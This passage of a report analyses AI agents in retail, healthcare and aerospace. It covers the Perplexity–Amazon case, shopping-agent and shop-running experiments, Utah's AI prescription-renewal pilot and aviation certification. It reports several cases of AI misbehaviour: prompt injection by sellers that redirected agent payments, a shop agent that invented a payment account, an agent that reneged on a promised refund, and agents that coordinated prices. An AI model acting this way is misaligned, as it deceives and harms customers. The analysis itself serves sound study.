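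At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had removed parts of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling applied only to the facts then before the court, so it may not protect a version of the agent that connects to Amazon differently.

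The most important safety issue in the case is probably whether agents must identify themselves. A shop that can recognise agents can notice when 500 strange orders come from the same one and pause them, but it can also block competitors' agents while allowing its own. A rule could require agents to identify themselves and limit the grounds on which a large shop may refuse them, but this case can't produce such a rule.

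### How agents choose among sellers

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft Research, built a simulated marketplace to study how shopping agents choose. In *Magentic Marketplace*, 100 customer agents looked for restaurants and home-improvement firms among 300 business agents, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid. The researchers had set what every customer wanted and what every business sold, so they could calculate how good each purchase was.

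The best models came close to the best possible result when the search returned a few suitable businesses, but they did worse with more choice. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total value that customers got fell from about 2,000 to 1,400 with GPT-5 and from about 1,800 to 600 with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a small share of the available businesses.

Every model also tended strongly to choose the first offer it received, which gave fast sellers an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones. If two restaurants were equally good, a tenfold advantage would give the faster one 91% of the customers, and a thirtyfold advantage would give it 97%. Restaurants in such a market would gain more from responding faster than from improving their food.

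The researchers then let some businesses cheat, using methods that ranged from fake awards and invented customer numbers to prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most. Prompt injection redirected all payments to the dishonest businesses when the customer agents ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may well do better. The marketplace was also much simpler than a real one, where customers can check reviews elsewhere and sellers have reputations to lose.

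Prompt injection is a particular problem in retail because sellers write much of what a shopping agent reads, including product descriptions and the text inside images. A dishonest seller can write an instruction once and reach every agent that opens the page.

Payment limits restrict what such an attack can achieve. Under a £50 mandate, an injected instruction can still steer the agent to a worse £45 kettle, but a £450 charge would be blocked. If the agent reads a seller's page before drafting the mandate, the attacker may be able to influence the limits too, for example with a false claim that a suitable kettle costs £450. The customer then has to notice the figure on the trusted surface. It would be safer for the agent to draft the limits from the customer's request alone, before it opens any seller's page.

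### An agent behind the counter

Anthropic has tested an agent that runs a shop instead of buying from one. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, emailed suppliers and answered customers on the office messaging system, while people restocked the shelves.

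In about a month in spring 2025, the shop's net worth fell from around $1,000 to below $800. Claudius bought tungsten cubes because an employee asked for one, then sold them at a loss. When someone offered it $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave discount codes to nearly anyone who argued for one, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Most of these errors are typical of an assistant that is too eager to please customers to run a shop well.

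Anthropic reported a second phase in December 2025. Claudius now ran on newer models and had better tools, including a record of its customers and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. Its loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures that made the agent look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It reduced the number of discounts but approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on similar models, so the second tended to share Claudius's weaknesses.

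Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the experiment how much each contributed to the improvement. The improvement also didn't hold when the *Wall Street Journal* put a version of the agent in its newsroom in late 2025. Journalists persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Anthropic's staff were friendly customers who liked to play tricks, but a shop on the open internet would also face professional fraudsters.

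### One success and eight in a row

A shop with two years of refund requests can use them to test an agent more systematically than a live trial would. The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), from the customer-service software company Sierra. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) gave an agent a written returns policy and access to a shop's database, and had a language model play the customer. They compared the final state of the database with the correct one, so an agent that apologised politely but refunded the wrong order failed.

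They also ran each task several times and reported pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

If the agent had the same 61% chance of completing every task and its attempts were independent, it would complete only 2% of tasks eight times in a row (0.61⁸). The actual figure was far higher, so the agent must have completed some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

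This difference matters to a shop. For example, two agents might both succeed in 90% of single attempts. Agent A always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the other, so its pass^8 is 90%. Agent B has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any task, so its pass^8 is 43% (0.9⁸). The shop can find out which requests agent A fails, such as exchanges of discounted items, and send those to staff. It can't do this with agent B, and a customer who gets a correct answer on Monday may get a wrong one to the same question on Tuesday.

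Scores have risen substantially. On τ²-bench, the successor to the original test, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 92% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks. Several stronger models have come out since. But developers mostly publish only the single-attempt figure. With a 92% single-attempt success rate, pass^8 could be anywhere from 51%, if failures are random, to 92%, if the same tasks always fail. The simulated customers also weren't particularly trying to cheat the shop, as the journalists were.

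### Whether retail errors are cheap

Retailers can argue that agents' errors matter little because customers can return the goods, and for scattered errors this is largely right. Suppose agents make 100,000 purchases a month at an average of £45, and 1% are wrong. If 600 of the 1,000 affected customers return the item, at a cost to the shop of £10 each, and the other 400 keep something they have no use for, the total loss is at most £24,000, or about 0.5% of sales. People also order the wrong thing, and retailers already plan for returns.

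The argument is weaker when many errors happen at once. Suppose instead that each month has a 1% chance of a fault that affects every purchase, perhaps because an update makes the agent misread a common size label. The average number of wrong orders is still 1,000 a month, but in 99 months out of 100 there are none, and in the other month there are 100,000, worth £4.5 million. The returns desk can't cope, and customers wait weeks for refunds, including those who need the money. Testing before the update would probably have missed the fault unless somebody happened to test that label.

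A shop can limit this kind of fault with ordinary software. It can cap how many orders or refunds one agent makes in an hour, release updates to a small share of customers before the rest, and halt sales when one product suddenly accounts for an unusual share of orders. These controls work even if nobody predicted the fault, but the shop can only cap an agent's orders if it knows which customers are agents.

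Some harms also never lead to a return. If a customer's agent buys a kettle by taking the first offer instead of the best one, the kettle still works and she doesn't know that a better one cost £5 less. The payment mandate shows that the purchase went as she had agreed. The shop may also learn to refuse refunds. When Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 4.6 through a simulated vending business in February 2026, with instructions to maximise its bank balance, the agent promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it.

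In a version of the simulation with several competing agents, the same model proposed that they all charge the same prices, and the others raised theirs. Agents may not even need to discuss prices to keep them high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were.

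Both results come from simulations with few sellers, and price coordination is harder when customers have many shops to choose from. Shopping agents could make it harder still if they compared prices more thoroughly than people do, although the agents in Magentic Marketplace mostly didn't. If sellers did coordinate prices, being able to return goods wouldn't protect customers. A 5% increase on a £45 kettle would cost each customer £2.25, or £225,000 across 100,000 customers. Each would have received the right kettle at the price they agreed to, so only someone comparing prices and costs across the whole market, such as a competition authority, could see the overcharge.

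## Healthcare: an AI system that renews prescriptions

People with chronic conditions often take the same drug for years, but someone has to renew the prescription every few months. In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system renew prescriptions, the first US state to do so according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. The system belongs to Doctronic, a New York start-up that also offers a free medical chatbot and video visits with doctors. The AI interviews the patient, judges whether the drug is still suitable and can send the renewal to a pharmacy.

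Utah law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test AI under supervision. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Despite the title, both parties signed it in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Either party can end it at any time.

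### Which prescriptions qualify

The patient must live in Utah and already have a prescription from a licensed provider. The drug must be on an approved list of about 190, including vitamin C, melatonin, antidepressants, contraceptive pills and blood thinners. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug or change a dose.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It is doubtful that the list excludes the last group, because it includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and the memorandum names kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests among the results that would help with renewal decisions.

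### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Imagine a 70-year-old woman in rural Utah who takes apixaban, a blood thinner that prevents strokes. Under the agreement, her renewal would go like this:

1. She proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle or its label.
2. The system matches her name, reads the drug and dose, and looks her up in Surescripts, a national network that holds records of prescriptions. If she has a newer prescription with a different dose, her case goes to a doctor.
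3. The chatbot asks how she takes the drug, what it is for, whether it is working and whether she has had side effects.
4. It asks about allergies, recent illnesses, blood tests and everything else she takes, and checks for harmful interactions.
5. The system compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor.
6. The pharmacy receives a renewal that is labelled as coming from an AI system, and the pharmacist can refer it back to one of Doctronic's doctors.

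The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the system is supposed to hand over any case that is complex or contains conflicting information. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that when a reporter in Salt Lake City tried to renew a normally eligible prescription, the system refused and transferred the reporter to a video chat.

The interview depends heavily on what the patient knows and thinks to mention. If the woman has been taking ibuprofen from the supermarket for her knees, her risk of serious bleeding is higher, but Surescripts has no record of it. If her kidneys have weakened since her last blood test, the drug may be building up in her body and she may feel nothing. Similarly, a pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) said that the system, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of a patient taking lisinopril, a drug for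 high blood pressure.

### When a doctor checks

The agreement has three phases, in which doctors' checks come later and then become rarer.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Early news reports described a much larger first phase than the signed agreement, which requires 250 patients in total. Axios and the Becker's Hospital Review article *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, both following Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The approved list has at least nine classes, so this would mean at least 2,250 prescriptions.

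Phase 1 is human approval, and Phase 2 is a form of human monitoring. Checking afterwards still has some value because a mistaken renewal causes harm gradually. A doctor who finds a mistake a week into a 90-day supply can spare the patient 83 days of the wrong drug, but is too late to prevent a bleed on the third day. The agreement sets no deadline for these later reviews, although the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) promises them "soon after the prescription is issued".

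The department requires Doctronic to demonstrate consistent safety before it moves to Phase 2, and progress has been slower than the company hoped. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. In October, the Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. Either the pilot had attracted fewer than 250 patients in nine months, or the state had kept the first phase going longer than the agreement required.

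### What the doctors made of it

In May, Utah published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those cases. For every 100 requests, then, doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommended renewals and thought about 9 of the 28 referrals were too cautious.

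| System's decision | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a doctor | Too cautious | 9 |

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually approved the renewal. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises the figure from 91% to 97%. The second review could only raise the figure, because it didn't cover renewals that the first doctor had approved, some of which another doctor might have questioned. Neither doctor was satisfied with the remaining 3%, or about two of every 100 requests.

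The doctors work for Doctronic and judged the renewals on information the system had gathered. If the woman on apixaban didn't mention her ibuprofen to the system, the doctor reading her interview wouldn't know about it either and would agree with the system.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This is a sensible baseline, since two good doctors may differ on whether a patient needs a blood test before a renewal. But two systems could have the same agreement rate even if one sometimes skips an optional test and the other sometimes renews a drug that is causing a patient to bleed.

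The severity of each disagreement therefore matters more. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying no, minor or minor-to-moderate risk. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. A third party that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

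Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help the nine patients in 100 whom the system held up needlessly, but it could also let through some of the 19 whom doctors agreed it was right to stop. The earlier reviews would also be weaker evidence about the changed system.

### What 250 clean renewals would establish

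If doctors reviewed 250 patients' renewals and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (3/250, the 95% upper limit under the rule of three). At that rate, there would be about 1,200 serious errors among 100,000 patients. The true rate may be far lower, but a sample of 250 patients is too small to establish that.

| Patients reviewed without a serious error | 95% upper bound | Errors in 100,000 |
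|---|---|---|
| 250 (Phase 1) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (Phases 1 and 2) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

To reach 30,000 reviews with the 10% sample in Phase 3, Doctronic would first have to renew prescriptions for almost 290,000 more patients.

These bounds assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice 60%, the bound after 250 patients rises from 1.2% to 2% (1.2/0.6). The bounds also apply to the average failure rate across very different drugs. The list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients is an average of 1.3 per drug. If five of the 250 took apixaban and all five renewals were sound, the failure rate for apixaban could still be as high as 45% (1 − 0.05^(1/5)).

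Tests on simulated patients would narrow this uncertainty fastest. Doctronic could run the system on 3,000 simulated patients who take apixaban and have a reason not to continue, such as black stools, a new painkiller or surgery next week, and count how many of the prescriptions it renews. This would put no real patient at risk, and Doctronic could run far more tests for risky drugs than for vitamins. The cases would have to differ from one another, and doctors outside the company should write them.

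Reviewers should also see more of the patient's medical record and less of the system's work. An outside doctor who decided from the full record, without seeing the system's recommendation, could catch problems that the interview missed. The state has begun an independent evaluation, but it could miss the same problems as the company if the evaluators only reread the interviews.

The most important question is whether patients come to harm, and answering it takes far more patients. Suppose 2% of patients on some drug normally go into hospital within 90 days, and renewal by the system raises this to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 14,000 patients who used the system and 14,000 similar patients who used a clinic. The 12-month pilot had not clearly passed 250 patients by autumn, so it won't reach that number.

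The agreement's reporting rules wouldn't solve this problem. Doctronic sends the state monthly figures on renewals, refusals, doctors' agreement and complaints, and must report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware". If the woman on apixaban has a bleed, she will go to an emergency department, which has no particular reason to tell Doctronic. Linking the company's renewals to hospital records would catch such cases even if no one complained.

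### The licensing board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which licenses the state's doctors, learned of the pilot after it had started. In April, the board asked the state to suspend it immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of the 14 members (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that a clinician needs to reassess the patient at each renewal, and that people who renew without this may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

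The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. This answers the board's concern for Phase 1 but not for the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, wrote to the board in June to support strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy defended the system more fully in its memorandum of 6 May. Critics wanted the system to consult each patient's medical record, and the office replied that clinicians often renew prescriptions without one. Covering doctors work through queues of requests with limited review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission, for 30 days or the quantity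 last dispensed. The office also cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so strictly requiring a record could exclude the people the pilot might help most.

The office also acknowledged weaknesses in this comparison. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may have known her for years. Past records matter most in chronic illness, because the doctor needs to know what has changed. The office still recommended that Doctronic encourage, rather than require, patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and that it record why any patients decline.

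It justified this partly by saying that the approved list already left out the drugs for which records matter most. Two pages later, it proposed new restrictions on several drugs that were still on the list:

- Flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, should come off it.
- Patients on apixaban and two similar drugs should answer specific questions about bleeding, painkillers and planned procedures, and any "yes" should go to a doctor. They should start with a 30-day supply and see a doctor at about 90 days.
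- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a recent blood test on file.

With these questions, the system would probably have discovered the ibuprofen. But clinical experts had reviewed the list before the launch and recommended removing several drugs, and flecainide had stayed on. It was reconsidered only after public criticism from members of the medical and pharmacy boards. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state had dropped two drugs by November.

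### Who answers for a mistake

Doctronic's page *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* says the programme carries medical malpractice insurance. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the policy holds the system to the same standard as a doctor. However, the state's agreement doesn't list insurance as an obligation. For the first months, Doctronic's terms of service also said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If enforceable, these terms could have prevented patients from claiming on the insurance.

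The office told Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and not to apply the cap to renewals, and the state has since reported updates to the terms. Under the agreement, the state won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as the doctor doesn't deal with the patient directly. That leaves the company as the obvious party to sue, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts haven't yet settled whether such a company has a doctor's responsibility.

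### Most health AI does paperwork

Few health organisations use AI the way Utah's pilot does. The State of Utah's slides list AI's current benefits to clinicians and patients as taking notes during visits, answering doctors' questions from published evidence, giving patients information and drafting paperwork. Straight Arrow News adds hospital scheduling and software that flags abnormalities in medical images. Many of these systems are assistants rather than agents. For example, a "scribe" listens to a consultation and writes the note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. It would become an agent only if it also booked the follow-up or submitted the bill.

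Healthcare can therefore look like both a slow and a fast adopter of agents. A hospital group might use them to book appointments, chase unpaid bills and sort referrals at 30 clinics, but use none in treating patients. It could accurately be called an advanced user in administration and a beginner in clinical care. The surveys that rank healthcare near the top or the bottom mix these two kinds of work. Yet even a clinical pilot with perhaps a few hundred patients makes national news because it is the first of its kind.

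The distinction is useful, but administrative work can also do harm. If a scheduling agent classifies an urgent referral as routine, a patient may wait three months for a scan she needed within a week, without any clinician having decided that she should. Insurers and regulators already worry that AI scribes inflate bills by recording more diagnoses. A wrong diagnosis also stays in the record, and a system that renews prescriptions may later rely on it.

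### Agents in a simulated medical record

Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025), mainly at Stanford, built *MedAgentBench* to test whether an AI agent can safely change a patient's record. Most tests of medical AI use exam questions, which are a poor measure of this. They created a simulated record system with 100 realistic patients and more than 700,000 pieces of data, and doctors wrote 300 tasks in ten categories. In one category, the agent looks up a patient's latest magnesium level and, if it is low, orders a replacement dose according to written instructions. The agent uses the same kind of interface as real hospital software, and the researchers check its answers and orders automatically.

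The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 70% of the tasks. It completed 85% of the tasks that only required finding information, but 54% of those that required changing something. A hospital that judged the model by its answers to questions about patients would have badly overestimated its ability to place orders.

Scores then rose quickly. A follow-up, *MedAgentBench v2*, reported about 91% for an agent that ran on GPT-4.1 with better tools and instructions. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so current models would probably do better. But even a perfect score would be limited evidence, because the 300 tasks are of only ten kinds and the agent is told what to do in each. Doctronic's system has to work out from a conversation whether anything is wrong, which an agent might be unable to do even if it could place every magnesium order correctly.

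### What happens to doctors who work with AI

Every phase in Utah relies on doctors to catch the system's mistakes. The best recent evidence on how AI affects doctors' work comes from studies of assistants and detectors, not agents.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a small randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors were given six written cases with diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT. One group received only sound suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All the doctors had been trained to use AI critically, and they were free to ignore the suggestions. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. Doctors might take more care with real patients than with written cases, or less care when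 they face a long queue of renewals that are nearly all correct. If Doctronic's reviewers see the recommendation before they decide, automation bias could account for part of their 91% agreement.

Doctors may also lose skills that they stop using. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel by camera. In examinations done without AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall.

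Doctors who spend all day reading the system's interviews don't get practice conducting their own. This should have little effect while most doctors still renew prescriptions themselves, but it could matter a great deal after ten years of Phase 3, because the doctors responsible for the hardest cases might have no experience with routine ones.

The most encouraging study is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. It tested a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and warns them of possible errors, and it covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. OpenAI supplied the underlying model and had an interest in the result. Independent doctors who rated a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians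 who had the tool. Patients reported similar recoveries whether or not their clinician had it, so the study doesn't show that the tool improved patients' health.

Penda's clinics use AI to check clinicians' decisions, the reverse of the arrangement in Utah, where a person checks the AI's. Software doesn't get bored, and if it misses something, the clinician has still examined the patient. The Kenyan result is therefore stronger evidence for using AI to check the renewals that doctors rush through than for Phase 3. A system like Doctronic's could do this with few changes, although it would save doctors much less time.

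### Where federal device law applies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress excluded software used to run a health facility's administration from the definition of a device, so an agent that only schedules or bills generally needs no FDA review. Congress also excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information about a patient or medicine in general, must advise a health professional, and must let that professional review the basis for its advice so that they don't have to rely mainly on the advice itself.

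Under these conditions, the colonoscopy detector is a device because it analyses images. A tool like Penda's could probably avoid device regulation in the US if it explained its warnings well enough. A system that deals with patients and sends prescriptions on its own fails the third and fourth conditions.

The FDA loosened its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* in January 2026. It had expected exempt software to give a health professional a list of options. It now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This helps a company whose software advises a doctor to renew a prescription, but it doesn't cover software that itself renews prescriptions.

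Utah can't waive federal law, and its agreement makes Doctronic responsible for any federal permits it needs. Yet according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. This lets the pilot continue, but it isn't evidence that the system is safe, because the FDA can decline to intervene without examining it. It also leaves a state office to evaluate the system as the FDA would a medical device, but with much smaller samples.

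### Where doctors are scarce

The argument for wider use is that some people can't easily see a doctor. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets and waits six weeks for an appointment may stop taking them. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic said that all but five of Utah's counties had a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, who expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035.

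Both Doctronic and the state cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed. Renewals could prevent only a small part of these deaths. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, including the cost of the drug. That would be 37,500 deaths a year. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so even if the system removed all of this friction for everyone in the state, it would prevent about 375 deaths a year.

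Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on who uses the system. If 5% of 100,000 users would otherwise have gone without their medicine, it helps 5,000 people. A run of 250 renewals without a serious error can't rule out 1,200 such errors among 100,000 users. Even with that many, the system would do more good than harm as long as the average error was less than about four times as bad as the average gap in treatment. But if most users already have a doctor and use the website because it's quicker, perhaps only 0.5% would have gone without. The system would then help 500 people, and the same error rate would be hard to defend. Pavelle says repeat use is "off the charts", which could be true of either group. The state said in spring that it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

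The state's newer pilots use some of the lessons from Doctronic. Nolla Health began offering AI-generated prescriptions for acne in October, limited to eight creams and gels. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 weekly. If they find no serious errors in all 500, the rate of such errors could still be 0.6%, but the most likely harm is dry or peeling skin, so this pilot needs much less evidence. HealthDay reports that Nolla met the licensing board before approval and that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

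August AI will renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, as Doctronic does. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI will start with lower-risk drugs from a list of about 148, and will have better access to patients' records, clearer terms on liability and evaluation by a third party. August AI needs the state's written approval before it reduces human oversight.

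Doctors are in short supply, but having them keep approving renewals of riskier drugs would take relatively little of their time. If the system conducts the interview and a doctor spends two minutes on each case, 100,000 renewals take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time doctors for a year. Patients would wait hours for an answer instead of minutes, but some now wait weeks for an appointment. Two minutes gives doctors little time to resist automation bias, so the state would need to test them with planted errors. The state could reasonably let the system renew vitamin D without a doctor's approval.

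## Aerospace: certification rules and systems that learn

Utah let Doctronic renew prescriptions while the state was still gathering evidence about the system's safety. An aircraft maker has to convince a regulator, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with evidence produced before any passenger boards. Both regulators have decades of experience with aircraft software, but their usual methods suit programs that engineers write line by line. These methods work poorly for systems that learn from data, and hardly at all for agents that run on language models.

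EASA's main attempt to deal with this is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a set of draft rules open for comment. EASA published it on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety.

EASA's proposed rules are not yet in force. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the final decision for 2027. It also scheduled a second proposal for early 2026, which would adapt the general requirements to particular fields such as aircraft design and air traffic control. That proposal had not been published as of September.

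Manufacturers don't have to wait for the general rules, because a regulator can write a special condition, a requirement for a novel feature that existing rules don't cover. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* takes this route and builds on EASA's earlier guidance. Progress has been slower than EASA expected. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that EASA was preparing to certify a system in 2025 that would assist a human operator. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* gives a later estimate of early 2026 for a system that detects nearby aircraft.

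### From assistance to advanced automation

EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes four levels of AI, classified by how the AI shares work with people. The table applies the levels to a flight whose destination has closed because of a storm.

| EASA level | Name | What the system might do | Covered by NPA 2025-07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | Sorts weather data that plays no part in the crew's decision | No |
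| 1 | Augmentation and assistance | Suggests another airport | Yes |
| 2 | Human-AI cooperation or collaboration | Chooses an airport and enters the route while the pilot supervises | Yes |
| 3 | Advanced automation | Diverts the aircraft with little or no human intervention | No |

Level 1 systems are assistants, but Level 2 systems can be agents, so the proposal doesn't exclude agents simply for being autonomous. EASA first covered Level 3, where the person may be elsewhere or absent altogether, in draft guidance released in June (EASA, 2026).

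At Level 2, the pilot is meant to notice when the system makes a mistake. But EASA writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and it advises regulators to ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Diversions often happen in such conditions, and a pilot dealing with an engine failure has little time to check why the system selected one airport over another.

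### Three billion hours without a failure

On large aircraft, a failure that would probably cause a crash with many deaths must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. The limit comes from a rough calculation. When regulators developed it, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the allowance equally:

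10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

By the rule of three, a manufacturer that relied on testing alone would need three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 100 years to accumulate those hours, and changing the software during that time would mean starting again.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the aircraft follows the majority. If three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, two will rarely fail together. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that their failures are independent would take as much testing as before.

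Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a system has run for t hours without failing, and the testers had no reason beforehand to think one failure rate likelier than another, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s)

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of completing a ten-hour flight without one is 99.9%, which means about one failure in every 1,000 flights.

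Simulation can provide the flight hours. A thousand computers, each simulating flight at 100 times its real speed, would complete three billion hours in about three and a half years. But the simulator would have to include the rare conditions that cause failures, in realistic proportions. If its designers never thought of ice blocking two sensors at once, no number of simulated hours would show how the system handles it.

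### Evidence from how engineers build the software

Since testing can't establish such low failure rates, regulators also rely on evidence about how engineers wrote and checked the software. The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. It assigns software a level based on the worst effect a fault could have, and more severe effects require more checks. The failure rates in the table come from separate rules for aircraft systems, and DO-178C doesn't assign such rates to software.

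| DO-178C level | Worst effect of a fault | Limit for the system, per flight hour | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement in the code |
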